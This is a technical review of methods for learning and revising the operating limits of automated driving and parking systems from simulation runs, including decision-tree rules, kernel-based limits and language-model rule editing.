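A program organises the causes into a fault tree, working backwards from the worst event, a collision with injury. At each step it looks up the causes of an event and joins them with "and" if all are necessary or "or" if one is enough. For example, a collision might need both a pedestrian in the lane and a car that does not stop, and the car might not stop because the detector missed the pedestrian or because the road was slippery. The program continues until it reaches events with no further causes, and attaches the operating conditions to those events.

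Finally, each attribute gets a unit and a set of ranges, in line with guidance from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group. These are the ranges for four of the attributes:

| Attribute | Unit | Ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle lighting | lux | low below 50, high from 50 to 150 |
| Rain | cm per hour | light below 0.25, moderate from 0.25, heavy from 0.77 |
| Fog | visibility in metres | five levels, from 1,610 or more down to below 60 |
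| Car speed | km/h | low below 31, medium from 31 to 60, high from 60 |

The ranges sort conditions into classes but exclude almost none, since together they cover any amount of rain, any visibility and any forward speed. A speed of exactly 60 km/h belongs to two classes. The ranges become operating limits only when someone decides which classes the system may drive in. The speed classes also suit a road better than a car park. Esen and Liao cap the speed of the project's parking system at about 10 km/h, so it would always stay in the lowest class.

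### Seven rules from simulation traces

To revise the limits, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance fit a decision tree to data from simulation traces. The tree's thresholds are set the same way as in NSGAII-DT's trees, and each path from root to leaf becomes a rule that classifies a set of conditions as inside or outside the ODD. The printed rules have no units, so this table assumes the units of the ranges above. The paper gives no unit or range for the sun angle.

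| Rule | Sun angle | Lighting (lux) | Speed (km/h) | Rain (cm/h) | Visibility (m) | ODD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ≤ 0.19 | ≤ 60.48 | any | any | ≤ 4,828.34 | inside |
| 2 | ≤ 0.19 | > 60.48 | any | any | ≤ 4,828.34 | outside |
| 3 | > 0.19 | ≤ 107.18 | ≤ 43.79 | any | ≤ 4,828.34 | inside |
| 4 | > 0.19 | ≤ 107.18 | > 43.79 | any | ≤ 4,828.34 | outside |
| 5 | > 0.19 | ≤ 107.18 | > 56.64 | ≤ 1.84 | ≤ 4,828.34 | inside |
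| 6 | > 0.19 | ≤ 107.18 | > 56.64 | > 1.84 | ≤ 2,615.18 | inside |
| 7 | > 0.19 | ≤ 107.18 | > 56.64 | > 1.84 | > 2,615.18 | outside |

A drive at 60 km/h in rain of 1.0 cm per hour, with a sun angle of 0.5, lighting of 100 lux and visibility of 2,000 metres, is outside the ODD under rule 4 but inside it under rule 5. The printed rules therefore cannot be an exact copy of the decision tree, because a tree sends every combination of conditions to exactly one leaf.

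The most likely explanation is that rule 4 is missing an upper bound on speed. No printed rule has two bounds on the same attribute, even where the tree must have had two. For instance, rule 7 should cover visibility between 2,615 and 4,828 metres, but only the lower figure appears. If the tree first split the runs at 56.64 km/h and then split the slower ones at 43.79 km/h, rule 4 originally covered speeds between those two values. A program that kept only the last threshold for each attribute would print exactly these seven rules. This explanation is an inference, since the paper does not show the tree.

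Adding the missing bound removes the contradiction but leaves a strange limit. In light rain, the car may drive at 40 km/h and at 60 km/h, but not at 50 km/h. Engineers could avoid this by reading the list from the top and stopping at the first rule that applies. Rule 4 would then exclude everything above 43.79 km/h, and rules 5 to 7 would never apply. This limit would be safer but would differ from the one the tree learned.

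Rules 6 and 7 have a similar problem with fog. Above 56.64 km/h in very heavy rain, they allow the car to drive if visibility is at most 2,615 metres and forbid it if visibility is better.

The rules also leave large gaps. None of them covers visibility above 4,828 metres, so they leave out most clear days. Under the restrictive reading of an ODD, which allows only listed conditions, the car could not drive in good weather. The rules also set no minimum visibility, and Rule 1 has no speed limit. Rule 3 allows 43 km/h when the car can see 5 metres ahead, but a car with a detection delay of 0.2 seconds and braking of 7 m/s² needs 12.6 metres to stop.

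For a parking car that stays below 10 km/h, rules 4 to 7 matter only at speeds it never reaches, apart from the missing bounds in rule 4, which starts at 43.79. Rules 1 to 3 forbid only driving with lighting above 60.48 lux when the sun angle is at most 0.19. If the angle is the sun's height in degrees, the sun is on or below the horizon; if it is in radians, the sun can be up to 11 degrees high. This restriction would be odd, because the hazard analysis began with hidden pedestrians.

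Runs at 50 or 60 km/h exceed the parking system's own speed limit, so Nejati and colleagues would treat any failures in them as invalid. They left weather out of their own valet parking tests because they considered it non-essential in a confined car park. Rain and fog matter in an open car park, but engineers should check that they change the outcome at parking speed before setting a limit on them.

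### How a tree can learn the wrong direction

Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance do not report the number of traces, an error rate or any held-out runs, so readers cannot tell whether the strange rules describe the system, the sample or a mistake in the data.

A mistake in the data could explain the fog rules. The table of ranges gives fog as visibility, so a higher number means clearer air. If the traces instead recorded the amount of fog, a higher number would mean thicker fog. Rules 6 and 7 would then sensibly allow thin fog and forbid thick fog, and the upper bound of 4,828 in the other rules would exclude the worst fog instead of clear days. Engineers can check this by comparing the fog value with the picture in a few traces.

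Small samples could explain the speed rules. Suppose only three runs were faster than 56.64 km/h with rain of at most 1.84 cm per hour. If the car fails in 30 per cent of such drives, there is a 34 per cent chance (0.7³) that all three runs pass. If they all pass, the tree would put the whole region inside the ODD. Requiring a minimum number of runs per leaf, as in the emergency-braking study, reduces this risk.

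The timing of the scenario can have the same effect even with many runs. Suppose a pedestrian always enters the lane 3.0 seconds after the start, 45 metres from the car's starting point. At 30 km/h, the car still has 20 metres left and needs 6.6 metres to stop. At 50 km/h, it has 3.3 metres left and needs 16.6, so it hits the pedestrian. At 60 km/h, a car 4.5 metres long has just passed the spot when the pedestrian arrives. These results are correct for this scenario, but they would be a bad basis for a speed limit because real pedestrians enter the lane at varying times.

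Varying the pedestrian's timing removes the illusion. At a constant speed v, the car covers its stopping distance in

τ + v/(2a)

seconds, where τ is the detection delay and a the braking deceleration. A pedestrian who steps out within that time before the car arrives gets hit. With the same delay and braking as before, this dangerous period lasts 1.19 seconds at 50 km/h and 1.39 seconds at 60 km/h. Once the timing is random, the faster car is the more dangerous one.

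Correlated parameters can also cause a tree to split on the wrong one. If most of the foggy runs took place at midday and most of the clear ones at dusk, the tree might split on visibility when the light was the real cause, because both splits would sort the runs equally well. Drawing each parameter independently prevents this, but it also produces combinations that seldom occur on a real road, such as thick fog in a storm.

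### Constraints on the direction of a limit

Engineers know some things about a limit before they see any data. For example, if the car can handle 60 km/h, it should also handle 50 km/h in the same conditions. *Talking Trees* (2025) calls this property monotonicity and defines it to mean that when one input rises and the others stay the same, the prediction may move in only one direction. For the parking system, the predicted risk should never fall as speed or rain increases, and never rise as visibility improves.

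Suppose that 9 of 12 runs between 43.79 and 56.64 km/h failed, but only 1 of 4 faster runs did. An ordinary tree would put the slower group outside the ODD and the faster group inside. The constrained tree cannot assign the faster group a lower risk, so its best fit gives both groups their combined failure rate of 10 in 16, or 63 per cent, which puts both outside the ODD.

Constraints of this kind help most when data are scarce. In *Learning from Sparse Data by Exploiting Monotonicity Constraints*, Altendorf, Restificar and Dietterich (2012) added them to Bayesian networks, models of how quantities influence one another's probabilities. They used five public data sets on topics such as diabetes and car fuel consumption, and chose each constraint's direction from general knowledge, without looking at the data. The constraints improved accuracy, particularly with fewer than ten training examples.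 Engineers can use existing methods for trees; the overview *Monotonic classification* (2018) refers to several tree and rule learners designed for the purpose.

*Talking Trees* checks an already fitted tree by changing one input in each recorded case, holding the others fixed, and counting how often the prediction moves the wrong way. With the reconstructed parking rules, raising the speed from 0 to 70 km/h in light rain would move the prediction from inside the limits to outside and back to inside, and the last change would count as a violation.

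The contradictions are even easier to find. Two rules conflict if they have opposite verdicts and their ranges overlap on every attribute. A short program could check all 21 pairs of the seven rules and would find two conflicts, between rules 4 and 5 and between rules 4 and 6. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance store their ODD in a formal vocabulary meant to support automatic consistency checks. But in their printed example, the bound "≥ 0.77" for heavy rain is a label attached to the attribute, whereas a check for overlaps has to compare numbers.

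For some attributes, neither higher nor lower values are always safer. Brighter headlights help a camera in the dark but can reflect off fog. A low sun dazzles the camera, but a sun below the horizon provides no daylight. A monotonicity constraint on lighting or sun angle would therefore be hard to justify, and without one, rule 2, which forbids brighter lights, would survive. Monotonicity also doesn't supply a missing bound. If every run has a visibility of at least 100 metres and passes, a tree that allows zero visibility still satisfies the constraint. Engineers have to simulate lower visibility or set the minimum themselves.

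### A confidence score while driving

Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance also convert the fault tree from the hazard analysis into a Bayesian network that estimates confidence in the object detector at runtime. Each event becomes a node, and arrows run from causes to effects. Each node has a table that gives the probability of each of its states for every combination of its direct causes' states.

The "and" and "or" connections provide starting values for these tables. For "and", the network multiplies the probabilities of the causes. For "or", it calculates the probability that at least one occurs. If fog hides a pedestrian with a probability of 0.1 and glare does so with a probability of 0.2, at least one of them does with a probability of

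1 − (0.9 × 0.8) = 0.28

Both calculations assume that the causes are independent, but weather conditions often are not. If it rains 10 per cent of the time and the road is wet 10 per cent of the time, multiplication gives a 1 per cent chance of both at once. The real figure is close to 10 per cent, because rain makes the road wet. The network can represent this dependence only if someone adds an arrow from rain to wet road.

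During the drive, sensor readings replace the network's assumptions about the conditions. Suppose the detector works correctly in 98 per cent of dry situations and 85 per cent of rainy ones, and that it rains a fifth of the time. Before a sensor reports the weather, the confidence is 0.8 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.85, or about 95 per cent. Once a sensor reports rain, the confidence drops to 85 per cent.

The full model also includes evidence about the detector. One part measures how much of the training data shows relevant situations. Another uses Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the neural network repeatedly with random parts switched off. Widely varying outputs indicate high uncertainty. A third covers the quality of the testing.

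Experts normally set the first probability tables, and engineers can later update them from simulation data. This is a reasonable start, but the score only reflects expert opinion until someone compares it with outcomes. In a demonstration in CARLA, a script changed the weather while a car with a camera and lidar drove, and the network recalculated the confidence score from the weather, the type of road and the car's speed. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance do not report whether the detector failed more often when the score was low. A useful test would collect many new situations with a score of about 90 per cent and check whether the detector fails in roughly one in ten of them.

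The refined rules also fit poorly into such a network if it uses the original speed classes. The network would treat 40 and 50 km/h alike because both are "medium", but the rules put them on opposite sides of a limit. The engineers would have to redefine the classes using the new thresholds and estimate the tables again. If they used the same traces to set the limits and estimate the tables, a high confidence score inside the new limits would not be independent evidence that the limits are right.

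The rules concern object detection, since light, rain and fog mainly affect what the camera and lidar pick up. They do not cover how near a pedestrian might step out, whether vehicles are parked beside the lane, or how the planner responds to a correct detection. They are therefore weak evidence about the planner's limits, and would be even if they were well tested. An engineer could use the same method to find the planner's limits, but would need different attributes and would have to give the planner the pedestrians' true positions, as in the model-car tests.

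### Straight edges and curved ones

Adding bounds, constraints and more runs can repair the seven rules, but the tree's regions will still be axis-parallel boxes. Sorokin and Kerscher (2024), in *Guiding the Search Towards Failure-Inducing Test Inputs Using Support Vector Machines*, object that these boxes often include corners with no failures or no runs at all.

Their alternative, NSGA-II-SVM, replaces the tree with a support vector machine, which looks for the surface that separates passing from failing runs by the widest margin. To get a curved surface, it uses a kernel function, which in effect maps the runs into a space with more dimensions, where a flat surface can separate them. That flat surface is curved in the original space.

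In each round of the search, NSGA-II evolves a population of 20 scenarios. The program then labels all the runs so far, fits the support vector machine, and draws random conditions until 30 fall inside the predicted failing region. It simulates those 30 and starts the next round from the best failures found so far.

Sorokin and Kerscher tested the method on a valet parking system in PreScan, with a pedestrian crossing the car's path from the right. They varied the car's speed from 0.1 to 3 m/s, the pedestrian's speed from 0.5 to 2 m/s, and the time at which the pedestrian started walking from 0 to 5 seconds. These speeds are realistic for a car park, unlike those in the seven rules. The car had to stay at least 0.8 metres from other objects while moving. They gave each method about 1,000 runs and repeated the experiment ten times.

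| Method | Distinct failures, average |
|---|---|
| NSGA-II-SVM | 93 |
| NSGAII-DT (decision tree) | 69 |
| Random search | 28 |

The curved boundary seems to have helped, but the two methods also start their searches differently. NSGAII-DT starts each new search from failures it has already found inside a leaf, whereas NSGA-II-SVM first draws new conditions from the predicted region. The extra failures may come from these new conditions. A fairer comparison would also draw 30 new conditions from the tree's failing leaves.

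The count of distinct failures also gives little information about where the boundary is. Sorokin and Kerscher divided the possible outcomes into a grid, with 50 intervals for the distance measure and 50 for the car's speed at the closest point, and counted two failures as distinct if they fell into different cells. This avoids counting near-identical outcomes twice, a weakness of the earlier studies. But whether two failures share a cell doesn't show whether they came from similar conditions. Sorokin and Kerscher did not measure how accurately either method's boundary classified new runs, which is what matters for an operating limit.

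A search can find many failures and still map the failing region poorly. In *Can Search-Based Testing with Pareto Optimization Effectively Cover Failure-Revealing Test Inputs?* (2024), Sorokin, Safin and Nejati simulated a valet parking system on an even grid of conditions and kept the failing points as a reference. They then measured the average distance from each of these points to the nearest failure found by a search. Random search covered the region better than plain NSGA-II under the broadest of three definitions of failure, and equally well under the two stricter ones. A version of NSGA-II that rewarded variety narrowed the gap but did not beat random search.

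Sorokin, Safin and Nejati attribute this to the aim of the search, which is to find the best trade-offs between measures such as distance and speed. With two measures, the failing outcomes fill an area, but the best trade-offs form only a line within it, so a search that works well gathers its runs along that line. They did not test the versions guided by trees or support vector machines, which may cover more. Still, when refining limits, their result is a reason to add random runs, or runs chosen near the boundary, before fitting a limit of any shape.

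### Accuracy against a rule that people can read

The most accurate limit may be impossible to write down. Christensen and colleagues assign each recorded condition a bell-shaped score that is 1 at that condition and falls towards zero further away. They combine the scores with the same formula as the "or" connection above, so two nearby recorded conditions that each contribute 0.8 give 1 − 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.96. A condition belongs to the ODD if its combined score reaches a threshold.

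In one test on aircraft collision avoidance, the researchers declared part of the data forbidden and measured how much of that region each method wrongly accepted. A convex hull, the tightest shape without dents around the allowed data, accepted 54.7 per cent of new points from the forbidden region. The curved method accepted 4.2 per cent, and 0.55 per cent after the researchers gave it examples of forbidden points. However, its limit in this experiment consisted of 20,000 recorded conditions, each with its own bell-shaped curve. A computer can evaluate this limit and use the falling score to warn before the car leaves the ODD, but an inspector cannot find errors by reading it.

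That loss is serious because a reader can find the conflict at 60 km/h in the seven parking rules in a few minutes, without access to the data. A support vector machine fitted to the same traces might just as easily have allowed 60 km/h and forbidden 50, but the mistake would have been hidden in a formula. Regulators, operators and drivers also need readable limits to decide whether a particular car park is suitable.

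In *Online Identification of Operational Design Domains of Automated Driving System Features*, Salvi, Weiß and Trapp (2024) show that a limit can be readable without being especially strict. Their method learns the conditions in which a system meets its requirements, expresses them as statements people can understand, and updates these once the system is in use. In a case study of a lane-change assistant, they report a 55 per cent improvement in scalability, which allowed the assistant to operate in a broader ODD.

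How much a readable limit costs depends on the number of steps it may have. Take the invented parking car, which can stop if the clear distance ahead is at least 0.2v + v²/14. Four rows are enough to stay on the safe side of this curve up to 2.8 m/s:

| Speed up to | Clear distance at least |
|---|---|
| 0.7 m/s | 0.18 m |
| 1.4 m/s | 0.42 m |
| 2.1 m/s | 0.74 m |
| 2.8 m/s | 1.12 m |

This table has no false acceptances. It excludes just over a fifth of the safe combinations with a clear distance of up to 1.12 metres. Eight equal steps would reduce that to about a tenth, and most people could still read the table. With five or six parameters instead of two, the number of rows grows quickly, which is why trees end up with hundreds of nodes.

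A better choice of attribute can sometimes avoid the trade-off. If engineers calculate the stopping distance for each run and subtract it from the clear distance, a tree needs only one split, at zero, to reproduce the curve. This works when they know the physics behind the boundary. When they don't, as with fog and a neural network, they can first fit a curved boundary and use it to choose further runs, then write a stepped limit that stays on the safe side of the curve. The stepped limit has to pass the test on new runs because the car will follow it.

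## Changing an existing limit as little as the failures require, 2026

Refitting a decision tree after each batch of runs can produce a very different limit, because a few new failures can move the first split and all the thresholds below it. Anyone who approved the old limit would then have to review all of the new one. Two methods from 2026 keep the existing limit and change only the part that a failure contradicts. One edits a written rule, and the other reduces the influence of safe runs close to the failure.

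### Finding the rule that a run contradicts

In *Grammar-Constrained Refinement of Safety Operational Rules Using Language in the Loop*, Gaaloul, Ghazal and colleagues (2026) revise rules for a driving system while keeping its ODD and safety requirement fixed. Gaaloul also led the work on EPIcuRus, and the rules follow its grammar, in which "and" and "or" join comparisons between arithmetic expressions. Each rule predicts a pass or a failure whenever its condition holds, so a pass rule works like a joint operating limit.

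The method compares each rule with each run:

| Type of rule | Does its condition hold? | Outcome of the run | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rule | yes | pass | consistent |
| Pass rule | yes | failure | inconsistent (a false acceptance) |
| Fail rule | yes | failure | consistent |
| Fail rule | yes | pass | inconsistent (a needless exclusion) |
| Either | no | either | inconclusive |

Because of the last row, the method can miss safe conditions that a pass rule leaves out. Suppose a pass rule covers speeds up to 10 km/h, but the car also drives safely at 12 km/h. The rule's condition does not hold at 12 km/h, so the run is not inconsistent with the rule. The method can discover this needless exclusion only if a separate fail rule covers 12 km/h. By the same definition, a pass rule whose condition never holds is never inconsistent.

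### The smallest change that flips the outcome

Gaaloul and colleagues keep the planner and change the situation, the reverse of the 2020 counterfactual reruns. For each run that contradicts a rule, the program searches for the most similar set of inputs that produces the outcome the rule predicted. It measures similarity by the L1 distance, the sum of the absolute changes to all the inputs. The search starts with tiny changes and allows larger ones until the simulated outcome flips.

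In their example, a pass rule requires a speed above zero and a distance of less than 5.0 to the vehicle ahead. The car fails at a speed of 8.0 and a distance of 4.2, but the search finds that it passes at the same speed and a distance of 4.0. The boundary therefore lies between 4.0 and 4.2, and distance is the input to examine.

The search's result depends on the units of the inputs. The invented parking car from the first section fails at 2.5 m/s when a pedestrian steps out 0.80 metres ahead. It would pass if the pedestrian stepped out about 0.15 metres further away, or if the car drove about 0.27 m/s slower. The search would pick the distance, since 0.15 is less than 0.27. If distances were in centimetres, the 0.15 would become 15, and the search would pick the speed. Engineers can avoid this by scaling every input to its range before the search. They should also leave out inputs that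 a limit cannot use, such as where a hidden pedestrian will appear.

Each candidate in the search needs a new simulation, and the method treats the outcome as correct. Gaaloul and colleagues run each input once, and their method does not cover wrong labels. Random outcomes can therefore mislead the search, as they did Mullins's boundary search.

### A language model proposes the edit

The program then prompts a large language model to revise the inconsistent rule. The prompt contains the grammar, that rule, the consistent rules, and the pairs of inputs on either side of the boundary. The model may move a threshold, replace a comparison, or add or remove a condition, and must briefly explain its edit. In the example, it lowers the distance threshold from 5.0 to 4.1, midway between the passing and the failing input.

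A candidate has to meet three conditions before the program accepts it:

1. It must not contradict another rule. A solver checks whether a pass rule and a fail rule can both hold for the same input. This check would have caught the conflicts among the seven parking rules.
2. It must not make a previously consistent rule inconsistent with any recorded run.
3. It must reduce the number of runs that contradict the rule under revision.

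If a candidate fails, the program tells the model why and asks again.

The revised rule in the example is strange because it treats a car as safer when it is closer to the vehicle ahead. If the rule is read as an operating limit, it allows the car to drive 1 unit behind another vehicle but not 20 units behind it. If the units are metres and metres per second, a car with the parking car's brakes and detection delay needs 6.2 metres to stop from a speed of 8, so it would hit a stationary vehicle 4.0 metres ahead.

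This example is an illustration, not a result from the study, but it shows a weakness of small edits. The original rule already had the comparison backwards, and an editor told to change as little as possible will usually keep such a mistake. The three checks would also miss it, unless the rule set already contained a fail rule for short distances. A monotonicity constraint, requiring that more distance never makes the car less safe, would reject both the old and new rules.

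The labels can also hide the mistake because the study's safety requirement is that the vehicle stays in its lane. A car that stays in its lane but hits the vehicle ahead would meet that requirement, so a rule that accepts very short distances could fit the runs perfectly.

### Eight models and no remaining mismatches

Gaaloul and colleagues tested the method on a lane-following system in the BeamNG driving simulator. They used 198 runs with random inputs and started from a pass rule that genetic programming had produced in earlier work. The rule did not match 27 of the runs, or 14 per cent. They then had eight language models revise the rule, using the same prompt and grammar. With every model, mismatches fell to zero.

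Experts also rated the revisions. For semantic validity, they looked for comparisons that used an out-of-range value, an unknown variable or an unsupported operator. A score of 1 means that they found none. For minimal change, a score near 1 means a small edit and a score near 0 an extensive rewrite. The scores for seven of the models were:

| Model | Semantic validity | Minimal change | Clarity of explanation |
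|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| DeepSeek Normal | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Qwen3 Max | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| GPT-5 Instant | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| DeepSeek DeepThinking | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The rule from Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched all 198 runs, although the experts considered about four fifths of its comparisons invalid. It also had the clearest explanation, which Gaaloul and colleagues suggest is because models that make more changes also give more justification. A reviewer who judged the revisions by their explanations would have preferred the least valid one.

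These models date from 2025, so the ranking is of little use for choosing one now. Eight different revisions fitted the data equally well, which is more important than the ranking. GPT-5 Thinking reduced the rule to "ARG1 > 0 or ARG2 > 3", where ARG1 and ARG2 are two of the inputs. The eighth model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, added new conditions and a third input. Both revisions are consistent with all 198 runs, so only new runs in conditions where the two rules disagree could show which is right.

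A perfect fit is also easy to achieve. If one failing run had a speed of exactly 8.0, an edit could add the condition "speed < 8.0 or speed > 8.0", which follows the grammar and changes very little. The rule would then exclude that run but still allow speeds of 7.99 and 8.01. Repeating this for all 27 runs would remove every mismatch, but the engineers would learn nothing useful about the system. If they had instead tested a finished rule on 198 fresh runs and found no mismatch, they could have concluded with 95 per cent confidence that it misjudges at most about 1.5 per cent of such conditions.

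Several models made a different mistake by tightening the rule without evidence. Gaaloul and colleagues give the example of "ARG1 > 0" becoming "0 < ARG1 < 8". If the car also passes when ARG1 is above 8, the new upper bound needlessly excludes those values.

Some outputs also broke the grammar, because the prompt only instructs the models to follow it. The two DeepSeek variants scored 0.7 and 0.5 for grammar. One of them wrapped its rule in an extra pair of brackets and put it in a code block. Gaaloul and colleagues plan to add a parser that rejects any rule with the wrong structure, search for failures of the revised rule in simulation, and compare their method with decision trees. Without that comparison, it is unclear whether the language model improves on a simpler editor.

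*AutoSpec* (2026) uses symbolic search to revise safety rules for language-model agents rather than cars. It looks for edits that correct cases where the current rules allow unsafe actions or block safe ones. The search uses inductive logic programming, which builds logical rules from labelled examples.

### A limit made of safe runs

Christensen and colleagues do not write the limit as a rule at all. As the previous section described, their ODD consists of recorded conditions, each with a bell-shaped score, or kernel, around it. With a single parameter such as speed, the recorded condition xᵢ gives a new condition x the score

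αᵢ(x) = exp(−(x − xᵢ)² / (2σᵢ²))

where σᵢ sets the width of the bell. With several parameters, the exponent contains one such term for each. The combined score, or affinity, is

α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x))

for N recorded conditions, and x belongs to the ODD if α(x) is at least a threshold ζ.

The width depends on how close together the recorded conditions are. In the standard settings, it follows from

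σᵢ² = (κ − λ) × exp(−dᵢ/d̃) + λ, with κ = d̃² × ln N

Here dᵢ is the distance from condition i to its nearest neighbour, and d̃ is the median of these distances. The constant λ, a tiny fraction of κ, keeps the width above zero. A condition far from all others gets a narrower bell, so an isolated safe run extends the limit less than a safe run in a well-tested area does.

If engineers know of conditions that should be outside the limit, the program checks their affinity against a second, lower threshold ξ. While any of them exceeds ξ, the program takes the one with the highest affinity, finds the kernel that contributes most to that affinity, and multiplies the kernel's σ² by a factor c between 0 and 1. The other kernels keep their widths.

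### A failure at 34 km/h

Suppose a car has passed test runs at 20 and 30 km/h. The runs are 10 km/h apart, so d̃ is 10 and κ is 100 × ln 2, or 69.3. Both kernels then have a σ² of 69.3 × exp(−1), or 25.5. With a threshold ζ of 0.5, the limit extends up to 36.0 km/h.

The car now fails at 34 km/h. At that speed, the run at 20 km/h contributes only 0.02, but the run at 30 km/h contributes 0.73. Together they give an affinity of 0.74, so the limit falsely accepts the failure. Suppose the engineers choose ξ = 0.2 and c = 0.5. The program halves the σ² of the kernel at 30 km/h until the affinity at 34 km/h is at most 0.2:

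| Halvings | σ² of the kernel at 30 km/h | Its score at 34 km/h | Affinity at 34 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.5 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 12.8 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 6.4 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 3.2 | 0.08 | 0.10 |

After three halvings, the upper end of the limit has dropped from 36.0 to 32.2 km/h.

Christensen and colleagues prove that this procedure always ends. With two kernels, an affinity above 0.2 requires at least one kernel to contribute more than 1 − √0.8, or about 0.106. Each kernel falls below that value at every excluded condition after a finite number of halvings. Here, the kernel at 30 km/h takes three halvings and the other takes none. The proof requires that no excluded condition coincides exactly with a safe one, so if a simulator with random elements produces both a pass and a failure at 30 km/h, the engineers have to decide which label to keep before starting the procedure.

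The new end of 32.2 km/h follows from the spacing of the runs and the engineers' choice of ζ, ξ and c, not from the car's brakes or detector. If the real boundary is at 31 km/h, the limit still accepts unsafe speeds between 31 and 32.2 km/h, and the engineers would need a run in that range to find out.

The kernels are symmetric, so removing influence on one side of a safe run also removes it on the other. With a slightly stricter ξ of 0.1, the program would need a fourth halving, because the affinity after three is 0.101. The limit would then end at 31.6 km/h, but it would have a hole from about 26 to 28 km/h, between two speeds at which the car passed. The parking rules of 2025 had a similar hole at 50 km/h. This one comes from the method itself, and a car driving at 30 km/h could not slow to a stop without crossing it.

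The limit also excludes speeds below about 14 km/h, such as 10 km/h, although a slower car is normally safer. No run was that slow, and the method measures only how close a condition is to recorded ones. Engineers could add the slower speeds by hand or by running simulations at those speeds.

New safe runs change more of the limit than new failures do. If the car had also passed at 25 km/h before the failure, the median distance would fall from 10 to 5 km/h and every σ² from 25.5 to 10.1, so the upper end of the limit would drop from 36.0 to 33.8 km/h. This is sensible because closely spaced runs give less reason to extend the limit far beyond them. But the method makes a small, local change only when the new evidence is a failure. After adding safe runs, engineers have to recalculate the widths and review the whole limit.

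### Setting the threshold with held-out safe runs

Choosing a threshold of 0.5 in the example was arbitrary. Christensen and colleagues instead set ζ with conformal prediction, the kind of calibration that the lane-keeping monitors of 2022 used for their safety margin. The engineers keep some safe records out of the limit, calculate the affinity of each and sort them from lowest to highest. They also choose the largest acceptable share ε of needless exclusions. With n held-out records, the threshold is the affinity at position

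k = ε(n + 1), rounded down

With 99 held-out records and an ε of 10 per cent, k is 10, so the tenth-lowest affinity becomes the threshold. A new safe record from the same conditions has at most a 10 per cent chance of falling below it. An ε of 1 per cent requires at least 99 held-out records, because k would be zero with fewer.

In tests on artificial regions, the share of wrongly excluded points was close to the chosen 1, 5 or 10 per cent. The limits also excluded between 93.6 and 99.8 per cent of the points outside the region. However, the mathematical guarantee covers only wrongful exclusions and places no bound on false acceptances.

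If the threshold ζ is lower than the threshold ξ, a known failure could still lie inside the limit, so the program checks that ξ is lower. If it is not, the engineers can lower ξ, but this shrinks more kernels and can also reduce the scores of the held-out safe records.

### Artificial regions and aircraft

Christensen and colleagues compared their method with established ones on regions of known shape. Each method received 1,000 points from inside the region and then ranked 100,000 new points. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 if every point inside the region ranks above every point outside it. A Gaussian mixture describes the data as a sum of a few large bell-shaped curves.

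| Region | Kernel-based ODD | Gaussian mixture | Convex hull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square with one corner cut off | 0.992 | 0.998 | 0.988 |
| Ring | 0.990 | 0.998 | 0.901 |
| Two separate discs | 0.985 | 0.997 | 0.482 |
| Curved band | 0.970 | 0.983 | 0.332 |
| Region with five parameters | 0.856 | 0.882 | 0.632 |

The kernel-based ODD did far better than the convex hull on regions with holes or dents, but the Gaussian mixture outperformed it every time. Christensen and colleagues want a method that gives the same limit whenever it receives the same data, and they do not claim the highest accuracy. Shuffling the records 20 times changed the affinities by no more than a rounding error. The eight language models, by contrast, produced different rules from the same evidence.

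With five parameters, the kernel-based limit depends heavily on the threshold. At a ζ of 0.5, it wrongly accepted 86 per cent of the points outside the region, because small scores from many safe runs can combine into a high affinity. For example, a condition that scores only 0.01 from each of 100 distant safe runs has an affinity of 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.63. Useful thresholds for the five-parameter case lie very close to 1, so engineers who pick a round number by intuition could set a limit that accepts almost any condition.

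The same effect undermined the first version of the method, from January 2026. It used fixed kernel widths set by hand, so adding safe points pushed the limit further outwards. On a square with sides of length 10, the limit eventually reached 3.4 units beyond the true boundary. The revised version narrows the kernels as the data become denser, which reduced the overshoot to 0.1 units.

The method is also weaker on joint limits, because the bells can stretch along each parameter's axis but cannot tilt. It needs more data to reproduce a safe region that is a diagonal band, such as one where higher speeds need better visibility. With 1,000 points, the overlap between the learned and the true region (the area they share divided by the area they cover together) was 0.92 for a band parallel to an axis, but 0.81 and 0.74 for two tilted bands.

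In the aircraft test from the first section, a looser threshold helped only a little. Even at the most permissive setting, the limit included only 63 per cent of the known ODD for the vertical system, and 66 per cent for a second system, which avoids collisions by turning. The result for the vertical system was the same with 5,000 records as with 622,110, because the missing conditions did not occur in any of the records.

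Christensen and colleagues have not tested the method on driving. Their software can read a data format that carmakers use to label recordings, but all their experiments with realistic data concern aircraft. Some of the method's simplifications could cause problems on the road. It treats angles as ordinary numbers, so headings of 179 and −179 degrees count as far apart although they differ by only 2 degrees. It also measures distances between category codes. If engineers coded motorways as 1, country roads as 2 and car parks as 3, safe runs on motorways would count as stronger evidence for driving on country roads than for driving in car parks, only because of the numbering.

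### Narrowing and widening

Engineers need more evidence to widen a limit than to narrow it. A single genuine failure justifies narrowing, and a new limit that lies entirely within the old one cannot allow any condition that the old one excluded. Widening allows new conditions, and one successful run does not show that they are safe.

Narrowing a limit can still raise the failure rate. Suppose 10 of 1,000 drives inside a limit fail, and engineers exclude a region with 500 drives that all passed. The 10 failures remain, but the rate doubles from 1 to 2 per cent. An unjustified bound, like those some language models added, could have this effect.

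The rule-editing method normally narrows a limit when it corrects a pass rule that accepted a failure, and widens the limit when it corrects a fail rule that forbade a successful run. The program applies the same three checks in both cases. Gaaloul and colleagues therefore call a refined rule a hypothesis, "not an authorization to broaden the safety envelope". Their method does not change the ODD, so a rule that accepts more conditions does not by itself permit the car to drive in them.

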